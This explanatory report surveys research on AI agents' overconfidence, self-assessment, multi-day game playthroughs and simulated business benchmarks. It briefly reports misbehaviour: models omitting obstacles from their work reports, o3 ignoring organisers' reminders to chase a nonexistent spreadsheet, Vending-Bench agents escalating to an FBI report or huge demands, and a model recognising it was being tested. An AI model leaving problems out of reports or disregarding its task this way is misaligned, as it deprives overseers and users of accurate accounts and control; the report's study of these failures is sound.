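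Opus 5's low ratings don't necessarily mean that it was better at judging its own work. Opus 4.8 passed about 65% of the tests and rated itself at about 85 on average. Opus 5 passed about 97%, so a rating more than ten points too low would also be around 85. A model that always rated itself at 85 would overrate itself when it did badly and underrate itself when it did well. On one of the hardest tasks, rebuilding the PHP language, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both rated themselves at about 70, but Opus 5 scored only 7 and GPT-5.6 Sol only 14.5.

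Agents can be too pessimistic about how long a task will take them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked three newer agents to forecast their time on each of 222 tasks, then timed them on the same tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated its time on 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra on 66% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 63%. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own work will take.

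Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied agents' decisions to submit work as finished rather than their stated probabilities of success. They built 280 chains of 20 programming requests from the histories of 140 real projects. Each request builds on whatever code the agent left after the previous one. The agent starts every request in a fresh conversation and submits when it believes it has met the specification. Hidden tests then check whether it has, but the agent never learns the result.

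The ten models included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. When a request started from correct code, they completed it about 95% of the time. But they completed only 51% of the chains on average, from 39% for Opus 4.8 to 67% for Opus 5.5. If every request had an independent 95% chance of success, an agent would get through 20 requests without a mistake 36% of the time. In the study, agents got through 39% of the chains without a mistake. The completion rate was higher because they sometimes repaired earlier damage by the end of a chain.

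An agent that is right 95% of the time has good reason to be confident about a single request, but it continues in the same way after the 5% it gets wrong. The next request fails about twice as often when it builds on an unnoticed mistake, and agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. When the earlier code was correct, whether the agent or a human had written it made little difference.

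### Does a fresh reviewer judge better?

A company might ask a second agent to check the first one's work, since it has no earlier decisions to defend. There is some evidence for this from 2023, when Zhang, Press and colleagues found in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that GPT-4 could identify 87% of its own mistakes when asked about them separately. But those mistakes were false claims in answers to short questions, which are much easier to check than a change to a large program.

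In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the agents that judged finished work were badly overconfident, even though they had not done the work themselves. Using a different company's model as the reviewer did not help. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT's forecasts of success averaged 74% for its own changes and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 72% for its own changes and 91% for GPT's, so the models did not consistently favour their own work. In every combination, the reviewers were poor at distinguishing successful changes from failed ones, with AUROC between 0.39 and 0.57.

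Agreement between models was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the attempt, mostly that the task would succeed. Only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Cuadron and Gupta ran a larger test with current models. Each of their ten models reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half correct and half wrong, without knowing who wrote them. The reviewers were right 53% of the time on average, and, based on the published scores, even the best was right less than 58% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. GPT-5.6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6 Astra were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

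Those wrong samples came from work an agent had considered good enough to submit, so the obvious errors were probably gone. A reviewer might catch more in unfinished work, but once an agent believes the work is finished, a second look adds little unless the reviewer has new information.

### Why agents are overconfident

One proposed cause is the way developers score models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most training and evaluation rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model scores best by always guessing. If the test deducted four points for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%, as in the act-or-ask rule.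 Kalai and colleagues want the most widely used benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few separate tests of honesty would leave the incentive to guess in place.

Their argument about false statements extends to agents. If training rewards an agent only for completing tasks, the agent gains nothing by forecasting a low chance of success when it is about to fail. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in a simulated online shop. Training with the task reward alone left the model's AUROC at 0.56, close to chance. Adding a reward for accurate confidence raised it to between 0.82 and 0.88.

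Missing forecasts may explain part of that difference. The model trained on the task alone stated its confidence in the required format only 56% of the time, and Hathidara counted each missing forecast as 50%. An agent that often fails to give a forecast will score near chance even if it can tell when it will fail. Confidence also tends to change over a run, and a formula using only the step number and the length of the output scored 0.80.

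Another explanation for overconfidence is that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to instead of criticising them. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests this, having found that stated confidence exceeded the success rate for all three prompting methods it tested. The explanation would fit the early wrong beliefs that agents kept in CL-Bench, but it doesn't account for agents' overconfidence before they start a task or when they review another model's work.

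The evidence an agent collects can mislead it too. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found severe overconfidence in agents that searched for information, and attributed it to unreliable search results. A page that seems relevant can make an agent more confident without making its answer more accurate. Tests an agent writes for its own code can have the same effect. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents relied on such tests to decide they had finished, but the tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. An agent that has misunderstood a request will probably write a test with the same misunderstanding.

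Agents judge their own runs much more accurately when the record contains direct evidence. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long their finished runs had taken. When GPT-5.6 Sol could see the record of the run, its answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time, the factor rose to 5.4. An agent often has no evidence as direct as a timestamp for whether its work is correct.

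### Obstacles that agents leave out of their reports

An agent can also know about a problem and not mention it. This is misreporting, which differs from miscalibration, where the agent's own estimate is wrong. Suppose a missing file prevents the migration agent from checking customer balances. If the agent reports only that every check it ran passed, its estimate of the risk may be sound, but the engineer will not learn that one check never ran.

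OpenAI reported this kind of omission in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). In two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex. That fits misreporting, because an instruction can't make an agent mention a mistake it never noticed.

The finding doesn't show that the models meant to deceive anyone. An agent might find a way around an obstacle and no longer treat it as important, much as the summary of the migration left out the problem with the birthdays. A model that behaves better in other respects can also still give an incomplete report. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits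 Astra's better alignment partly to changes in how it grades attempts during reinforcement learning. The omissions in GPT-6.2 appeared after that improvement.

### What reduces overconfidence

The easiest remedy is to adjust the forecasts using past results. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2-Codex with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to actual success rates. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But the adjustment keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it could not improve the model's AUROC, which was only 0.58. Most of the corrected forecasts must therefore be close to the overall success rate of 35%. Under the four-to-one rule, the agent would ask for help with nearly every task.

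Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced calibration error by less, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the prompt lowered forecasts equally for good and bad work, so rescaling the forecasts could have achieved the same improvement. For the other two models, it lowered forecasts more on failures, and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude, though neither gain was statistically significant. Looking for bugs cost 52 cents per task instead of 23.

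In one example, a change added a field to the list of data that a library website fetches. An ordinary reviewer considered the change sensible and gave it an 85% chance of working. A reviewer told to find problems traced the data further and noticed that another function would still leave the field out of the result. This reviewer gave the change a 25% chance, and it failed.

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) predicted whether an agent would succeed from the probability its model assigned to each token it wrote, rather than from the agent's stated confidence. They summarised these probabilities over a whole run in 48 numbers, such as how much the probabilities varied within a step and how they changed between steps, and trained a simple statistical model on those numbers. The table compares the best version of this model with the agents' stated confidence on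 three sets of questions.

| Question set | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, trained | AUROC, stated | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, calibration error almost disappeared but AUROC barely changed, so the trained model seems mainly to have learned that agents usually fail these questions. On the other two sets, it also became better at distinguishing successes from failures. The study used models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and the method works only where the provider reveals token probabilities.

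In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) recorded the internal activity of three small open models as they worked on short programming and database tasks, and trained simple predictors of success on it. In all nine combinations of model and task, one of these predictors had the best AUROC, between 0.70 and 0.84 for the two Qwen models and between 0.73 and 0.79 for DeepSeek-Coder. The models' internal activity evidently contains information about whether they will succeed that token probabilities do not capture. The study did not compare the predictors with the models' stated confidence, and the tasks lasted at most ten turns.

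A developer can also train the agent to give better forecasts. Hathidara had Qwen2.5-7B state its confidence c at every step, then rewarded it according to whether the whole attempt succeeded (Y = 1) or failed (Y = 0):

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is p and the agent forecasts c, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². Changing the forecast affects only the last term, so the agent earns the most by stating c = p. In a text game about household tasks, training with this reward cut calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate. AUROC in the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10.

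The trained agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task were going well. Knowing which tasks are too hard helps an agent decide whether to accept a job. During a three-day job, it also needs to recognise when its attempt has gone wrong, and the evidence of improvement in that ability is weak.

Cuadron and Gupta therefore tried sending the agent a single message after each failed request, saying that verification had failed, and giving it one chance to repair its work. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. Giving the agent a fresh start without the message did not help. After a successful repair, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened.

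The repairs added 47 to 294 model calls per chain. They also increased the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Telling the agent once which tests had failed achieved about as much as telling it three times that something was wrong without saying what. Rare false alarms did little harm. When the researchers rejected one correct submission in ten, completion fell by at most two percentage points.

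## Games played for days

Someone playing a video game usually notices a mistake within minutes, because the character dies or a door stays shut, whereas an agent that submits faulty code may never find out. Games also have clear goals and visible progress, and finishing one can take thousands of actions that depend on earlier ones. Since early 2025, AI companies and hobbyists have let agents play commercial games for days at a time, often on a public livestream.

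Minecraft can require a long chain of dependent steps. The usual goal is to kill the Ender Dragon, which lives in a separate dimension, the End. The portal to the End needs up to twelve Eyes of Ender, and each eye requires an ender pearl and blaze powder. Blaze powder comes from monsters in a third dimension, the Nether, which players enter through a portal they build from obsidian. A player who loses the pearls can't finish until they find more.

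Epoch AI considers learning to play games a reasonable proxy for learning on the job, because both involve figuring something out from scratch. It chose an obscure board game for EBR-bench, but most games on public streams are famous. Fans have written complete guides to Pokémon, Minecraft and Portal, and the models' training data almost certainly includes many of these guides.

### What one playthrough can show

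A completed game shows that a particular model in a particular harness can finish it, but not how often. Even an agent with a 5% chance of finishing could succeed on its first attempt, so a single success is compatible with almost any level of reliability. People also hear more about successes than failures. If ten hobbyists each try an agent with a 20% chance of finishing, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds, and that run will probably get most of the attention.

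The harness can also handle many of the individual steps. If walking to the next town takes 200 button presses, an agent that chooses the right button 99.5% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting there without a wrong press. A single wrong press rarely matters in a game, but the agent has to notice it and correct its course. With a route-finding tool, the agent only has to decide to go to the next town, and ordinary software handles the presses.

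### Pokémon

In *Pokémon Red* and the nearly identical *Pokémon Blue*, the player explores a small world, trains creatures to fight, wins eight badges and beats a final series of opponents. Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at *Red* in February 2025. Claude received screenshots and some data from the game's memory, could keep notes, and had a tool for walking to a chosen spot. It had won three badges in Anthropic's earlier tests, but on the stream it wandered for days in a cave near the start, and it never finished the game.

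Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, in a project run by Joel Zhang, an engineer outside Google. According to Google's technical report on the model, this first run took 813 hours, during which Zhang was still changing the harness, and a second run with a fixed harness took 406.5 hours. The harness supplied a text version of the map and let Gemini delegate route planning and boulder puzzles to separate instances of itself.

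The same report describes how Gemini wasted many hours because of a false belief. In a later remake of the game, the player needs an item called Tea to get past some guards. Gemini looked for Tea in *Blue*, where it does not exist. Google also found that false statements sometimes got into the agent's summaries and lists of goals, which preserved them and could keep the agent pursuing impossible goals for a long time.

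An agent can keep acting on such a belief even after being directly reminded of its task. AI Digest's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes a week in which several agents were supposed to play games. OpenAI's o3 instead spent five days searching for a spreadsheet that it believed it had worked on earlier. AI Digest thinks the spreadsheet probably never existed. When the organisers reminded o3 of the goal on the first day, it played one session of the number puzzle 2048, said it would continue, and then went back to its search.

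OpenAI's GPT-5 finished *Pokémon Red* in August 2025 in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for o3, according to the developer who ran their public stream. More recently, GPT-6 Astra reportedly finished the remake, *Pokémon FireRed*, in 18 hours at its highest setting, compared with 96 to 200 hours for earlier GPT models. The 18-hour figure comes from MindStudio, a company that sells software for building agents, so it is weaker evidence than a developer's own log. If it is right, Astra took less than a twentieth of the time of Gemini's second run, though the game, the harness and the speed of the model's responses all differed.

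In September 2026, a system built around Jev, a decision model, finished *Pokémon Red*. A decision model picks an option from a list instead of writing text as a chatbot does. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reports that Jev took less than a week, by its developer's account, and that Claude Opus 5 coached it when it got stuck.

The combined system succeeded, but it is hard to say how much Jev contributed. Jev chose from a list that already excluded many possible mistakes, and Claude helped when Jev got stuck, which was also the problem that had stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. The run is therefore poor evidence that a decision model can manage a multi-day task alone, though a company that could buy both components might not care which did what.

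### Astra's 141 hours in Minecraft

In September 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI had GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours and streamed the whole run. OpenAI did not design the test. According to *Vals AI评测GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Astra built a semi-automatic farm for killing blazes and collected six blaze rods. It also killed several Endermen in the Nether and collected three ender pearls.

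Each rod makes two portions of blaze powder, so Astra had enough powder for twelve eyes but pearls for only three. It still had to find up to nine more pearls, locate the portal and defeat the dragon. It stored its rare items in a wooden chest at its camp and placed its bed beside the chest. In Minecraft, a player who dies reappears at their bed.

A creeper, a monster that explodes near players, then destroyed both the chest and the bed. IT之家 estimates that the lost items had taken around a hundred hours of work. Astra discovered the loss only later, according to Vals AI's account, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. The model then spent several hours growing potatoes while viewers urged it to get on with the game.

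Astra also changed what it wrote to itself. It repeatedly reminded itself to carry important items and never leave them in an unprotected chest. After mistaking sugar cane for a creeper, it reminded itself that the tall green thing ahead was only sugar cane. This mistake suggests it was working at least partly from images.

Reporters added emotions and motives to these observations. Tom's Hardware described Astra as "apparently sad and defeated" and wrote of a human-like lapse in motivation, while IT之家 wrote of frustration and post-traumatic paranoia. IT之家 also reported that researchers had not settled whether Astra was simulating an emotion or its behaviour had just deteriorated after a setback.

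Several less dramatic explanations fit the same behaviour. A player who has lost everything needs food, so growing potatoes is a sensible way to start again, and Astra may have failed to recognise when it had enough. A compaction summary written during the farming might have listed potatoes as the current task and made the dragon less prominent. Language models also tend to continue patterns in their record, and after an hour of farming the record would contain little else. The repeated warnings about chests and creepers could have made every trip away from the farm look too risky.

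Vals AI could test these explanations by restarting Astra from a saved copy of the world just after the explosion. If Astra resumed the quest once its recent history was removed, repetition would be the likely cause. If it resumed only after the warnings in its notes were deleted, the notes would be the likely cause. One explosion in one run isn't enough to tell which mattered, or whether Astra would usually react this way.

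Astra lost the items because it had stored everything that was hard to replace in one unprotected place. Its respawn point was next to them, so a single explosion could destroy both. Astra learned from the explosion and wrote down a rule against storing items this way again.

### A team that finished Minecraft

Tom's Hardware reported on 16 September that Astra had got further in Minecraft than any earlier AI system, but others soon went further. A single Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon in a run dated 15 September, using 37 high-level tools made for Minecraft. Another hobbyist project, published that month, paired a planner with a model that selects actions. It played on Peaceful difficulty, where most monsters do not appear, in a fixed world chosen for fast completion. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) cites both projects and describes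 a run at Google DeepMind with less specialised help.

Four agents started in a random world on Easy difficulty with a one-paragraph instruction to defeat the dragon, and could divide the work as they chose. They killed it after 27 hours and 14 minutes, or 109 player-hours. The median human takes 45 hours to finish the game, according to player reports on HowLongToBeat. The agents died 605 times in total, which means each died about once every 11 minutes.

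Each agent played by writing short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, a public software library for controlling Minecraft characters, and reading the text that came back, without using a screen or keyboard. A typical program ran for about half a minute. Mineflayer plans routes and reports the exact position of nearby blocks and creatures, even behind solid rock, so an agent using it would not mistake sugar cane for a creeper. The harness contained no game strategy, but the agents' general instructions were to check the result of each action, build reusable tools and record lessons in a shared memory.

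In less than two hours, the agents made iron tools, found diamonds and opened a way into the Nether. After five and a half hours, they had 15 pearls in a shared chest. Bringing back blaze powder took longer, partly because one agent burned to death while carrying twelve portions and a flying monster's fireball destroyed another pile of items. To find the portal to the End, an agent threw two Eyes of Ender, which fly towards the portal, from different places. It recorded their paths and calculated that they crossed at a point that was 43 metres from the portal room.

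The team then nearly lost as much as Astra had. One agent drowned while carrying all twelve eyes, which would have vanished a few minutes after its death. The drowned agent and one other sent a teammate the exact position and the deadline, and the teammate collected all twelve with two and a half minutes left.

Having four players helped. Astra, playing alone, had nobody to guard the camp or replace the pearls while it rebuilt. The team may also have been lucky that no creeper destroyed the valuable items it kept in a chest. A fair comparison would put Astra and Gemini in the same world with the same tools and repeat the run many times. DeepMind's run was the first the researchers launched, so they did not pick it from a series of failures, but Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show how reliably the team would succeed.

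The agents in this run kept what they learned in two ways. Usually, one posted a rule. After the fireball, for example, one agent warned the others, and two minutes later another explained the cause and a fix. The team also turned lessons into code. Nineteen minutes into the run, an agent found a fault in the way Mineflayer crafts items and told the others how to avoid it. A small function containing the fix later appeared in 655 of the team's 2,783 programs. Code that stopped leftover programs from interfering with new ones appeared in 1,519.

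An agent can overlook or misapply a written rule, as Astra may have done with its warnings. If the lesson is coded into a function, the agent applies the lesson whenever it calls that function. This works well for faults in tools, but less well for judgments such as when to stop gathering food.

Memory mattered because the agents produced far more text than could fit in their context. Each wrote about four million tokens, while their prompts averaged about 56,000 tokens per call. The harness compacted their records, and they had instructions to save work in progress and next steps in memory. Running the four players cost about $520 at introductory list prices, and the provider could serve 91% of their input from its cache.

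Agents also formed false beliefs, but teammates or later checks corrected some of them quickly. One agent's program reported that it was returning with twelve portions of blaze powder, one second after the agent had burned to death. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. In another case, an agent retracted a success that its program had wrongly reported. Agents could check these reports against the state of the game, whereas o3 had no equally direct way to establish that its missing spreadsheet had never existed.

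The agents took nearly 14 hours to kill the dragon, and it killed them 69 times. For about eight hours after opening the portal, they failed to deal with the ten crystals that kept restoring its health. Minecraft guides explain what the crystals do, and the model knows a great deal about the game from training, but it evidently did not always apply that knowledge when needed. Once one agent had pointed out the problem and worked out how to reach the crystals by climbing pillars of dirt, the team destroyed them all in under five hours and killed the dragon 39 minutes later.

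### Portal and Slay the Spire

Portal is a puzzle game in which the player creates pairs of linked doorways to cross a series of rooms. An enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play it from start to finish in early September. The run took just under 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The tokens would have cost $571 at list prices, though a $200 subscription covered them. According to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours*, Astra had no walkthrough or scripted help.

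The harness removed a major difficulty by pausing the game while Astra thought, so Astra didn't have to react to a moving platform or a gun in real time. Astra received screenshots and its character's position, planned a short sequence of inputs and then saw the result. The video without pauses lasts about two hours, so each call produced roughly two seconds of play, and thinking and other delays took up about 22 of the 24 hours.

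Astra may also have remembered solutions from training, since the puzzles are the same for every player. But it still had to recognise each room from images and carry out the solution in three dimensions. CozyBlaze advises against treating the run as a benchmark. A single run with no failed attempts for comparison gives little information about reliability.

The evidence on Slay the Spire consists of success rates rather than a single playthrough. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (ndwang, 2026) describes the sequel's basic design, which the original shares. The player draws a hand of cards and has limited energy to play them, then chooses a path to the next fight and adds new cards to the deck. The enemies get harder, and a player who dies starts again from the beginning.

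Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark covers both games. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that leading models, which could barely win months earlier, now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting but at most 20% at the hardest. A full game has roughly 50 rooms. If each were equally dangerous, a 90% win rate would mean a 99.8% chance of surviving each room, and a 20% win rate would mean a 96.8% chance. A fairly small increase in the danger of each room can therefore make a model that wins most games lose most of them.

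Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, reports on a study in which recent models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, played Slay the Spire at the hardest setting. They struggled especially in the later part of the game because they played too safely. That makes sense because the more dangerous fights offer better rewards, so a player who avoids them stays healthy early on but reaches the last enemies with a weak deck.

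On EBR-bench in July, agents made the opposite mistake by rushing ahead and taking too much damage. In both games, they had trouble weighing an immediate drawback against a much later benefit. Because their mistakes went in opposite directions, agents don't seem to be generally too bold or too timid.

Bad luck doesn't explain most of the losses at the hardest setting. *Amber Eye*, by the pseudonymous developer 8e9f, describes a specialised program that won 90 of 100 games with one character at one of the game's highest difficulty settings, which may differ slightly from the setting Epoch used. The program started with almost no knowledge of the rules and learned by updating its weights over about 13.8 million games, played in a month on a desktop computer. Language models play reasonably well without such practice, but still far below the level it makes possible.

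### Feedback, recovery and prior knowledge

The games differ in three ways that affect how much their results say about other long tasks.

| Game | When a mistake becomes visible | Usual cost of failure | What a model may know from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | A lost battle at once, a false belief perhaps after days | A walk back and some money | The whole route, sometimes from the wrong version |
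| Minecraft | A death at once, a destroyed chest on the next visit | Carried items and the time to replace them | Strategy and how to program a character |
| Portal | Usually within seconds | Repeating part of a room | The solution to every puzzle |
| Slay the Spire | Damage at once, a weak deck much later | The whole game | General strategy, but not the next map or cards |

Immediate feedback on individual actions does not always reveal a flaw in the overall plan. In Minecraft, an agent's death is obvious at once, but after opening the portal the team took about eight hours to work out that the crystals were undoing its attacks on the dragon. Claude and Gemini could still spend hours on a bad plan in Pokémon, even though they saw each new screen.

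The chance to recover seems more important. About 22% of the Gemini team's programs ended in an error. If one error had ended the game, the team would have had an 8% chance of getting through its first ten programs, but it completed 2,783. Most errors only delayed it. Recovery is much harder in Slay the Spire, because a player carries lost health and poor card choices into the next fight. This may partly explain why models do so badly at its hardest setting, although the difficulty of the enemies matters too.

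Prior knowledge makes a large difference. Dreamer, an earlier system that learned Minecraft by trial and error, needed about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, according to Scientific American. Expert human players take 20 to 30 minutes. The Gemini team had diamonds within two hours because it started with a model that already contained knowledge of what diamonds were for and how to reach them, and had a library that could locate blocks through rock. Its success shows that a general agent can use such knowledge for more than a day, but it doesn't show that the agent could have worked out the game for itself.

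Newer models can also do well at unfamiliar games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players have to discover, ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But these games are much shorter than Minecraft. A stronger test of multi-day learning would use a long game that models could not have seen in training, include many runs and report every one.

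The database migration combines the less favourable conditions. The agent knows databases in general, but no guide explains what the date 1 January 1900 means at this company. A wrong invoice doesn't give an obvious sign of failure, as an explosion or a lost battle does in a game. The agent can repeat a table copy as easily as a Minecraft player can try again after dying, but only until Friday evening, when the company starts sending bills from the new database.

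## Simulated businesses run over months or years

Unlike the Minecraft agents, whose single goal was to kill the dragon, an agent managing a simulated business has to keep it running. The agent uses tools to buy stock, set prices and pay bills, while a program simulates customers and suppliers. The clock advances only when the agent acts or asks for the next day, so a simulated year can take less than an hour of computing.

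The main score is usually the money left at the end. Researchers use it to measure coherence (acting consistently towards a goal over a long period). Most of the decisions are simple, so an agent that ends up poor has probably forgotten orders, abandoned its own plans or stopped working. But a bank balance combines hundreds or thousands of decisions into one number. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of this kind, points out that the final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

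### Vending-Bench and the early collapses

Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by having them run businesses. Their *Vending-Bench* (2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent searched the web for wholesalers, ordered by email and told a helper agent how to stock the machine. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated sales from the price, the weather and the day of the week. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its record but could store unlimited notes. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours.

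The table gives some of the results. The figures are averages over five runs, except those for the worst run. Net worth includes unsold stock, and the days are simulated.

| Model | Net worth | Worst run | Day the window filled | Day sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 52 | 86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 33 | 35 |
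| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 32 | 8 |

Many collapses began when the agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed that the goods had arrived by that morning, although they sometimes came later in the day. The helper then reported that there was nothing to stock. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but in its shortest run Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed while it still had $476, and tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, decided that a supplier had cheated it, and eventually demanded more than $30,000 within one second.

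Backlund and Petersson concluded that full context windows did not explain the collapses. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. Sonnet typically kept selling for 51 days after its window filled. This is good evidence against context rot, since the text in view had stopped growing by the time sales stopped. It is weaker evidence against forgetting, because a full window drops old text with every new message. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after the window filled, as expected if forgetting contributed.

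The first mistake is better evidence for the paper's conclusion. The delivery email was recent, so the agent probably still had it in its context window and misread it. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger window. Misplaced confidence fits these cases better, since an agent that doubted its belief would have checked the stock again that afternoon.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs made *Vending-Bench 2* harder than the original *Vending-Bench*. Suppliers may now overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. Agents also get better tools for notes and reminders. Each run lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt, and the agent's score is its final bank balance.

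The table combines the September 2026 leaderboard with the scores in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

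The best models now stay coherent for the whole simulated year. Andon Labs reports that they use their tools at a steady rate throughout and are good at finding low prices, so the differences between them probably reflect trading skill more than coherence. They could still trade much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's balance.

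A very capable model can also do badly. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about a post by Andon Labs. Fable recognised the test and recalled from the Vending-Bench paper how the simulator calculates sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were part of the test. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly. The suspicion may not have caused the small orders and weak bargaining, but the low balance clearly doesn't show that the model lost track of its business.

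### YC-Bench: a start-up with hostile clients

A badly chosen price in Vending-Bench reduces sales the next day. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test agents on mistakes that take longer to show. The agent runs a start-up for a simulated year with $200,000 and eight employees. It accepts contracts, assigns staff and pays salaries every month. A missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised reward. Repeated work for one client builds trust, which can halve the work on later contracts. But every completed contract also raises the salaries of the staff assigned to it.

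About a third of the contracts come from hostile clients. Once the agent accepts one, the simulator multiplies the work so that the deadline is nearly impossible to meet. The rewards look attractive, so the agent can identify these clients only from repeated failures. If it chose contracts at random and completed all the honest ones, it would earn 0.68 − 0.32 × 0.35 = 57% of the advertised rewards, before counting the wasted staff time.

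The harness keeps only the latest 20 turns of the record. The agent loses access to older information unless it writes that information on a scratchpad, which the harness includes in every turn. In April 2026, He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each, using three seeds (numbers that determine a simulator's random events). Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, GLM-5 $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 just over $1 million. Two other models made a profit, and seven finished below their starting capital.

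Scratchpad use was the best predictor of success. The top three models wrote 2.7 to 10.6 notes per 100 turns, while all but one of the others wrote fewer than one. The top three also noted which clients to avoid, and they accepted hostile contracts at a quarter of the next-best model's rate. But stronger models may both take more notes and make better decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 4.6 notes per 100 turns and still lost money, while Gemini 3 Flash wrote about two notes per run and averaged $394,000.

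Keeping more past turns in context had mixed effects. Three of the four models tested did best with 30 turns, while GPT-5.4 did best with 20. GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds rose by 123% with 30 turns. Each model did worse when the harness kept more turns than its best number, so a longer record did not replace good notes.

He and colleagues attribute 47% of bankruptcies to agents failing to spot hostile clients. Their results list 14 bankruptcies, and 47% of 14 is not a whole number, so the figure may instead be a share of failed contracts, which they also sorted by cause. Either way, lost context can't fully explain the failures, because a single command shows how often the company has succeeded and failed with each client, no matter how much of the record the harness has dropped.

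### How one start-up went bankrupt

He and colleagues describe one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's two bankruptcies. At turn 7, Sonnet wrote two sensible rules on its scratchpad: accept a contract only if its staff could finish the work before the deadline, and take one contract at a time.

At turn 8, it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them. Employees split their time among all their assigned contracts, so accepting several at once can be ruinous. Suppose the staff complete 30 units of work an hour and each contract needs 900 units within 60 working hours. One contract alone would take 30 hours, but four at once would take 120, so all four would miss the deadline.

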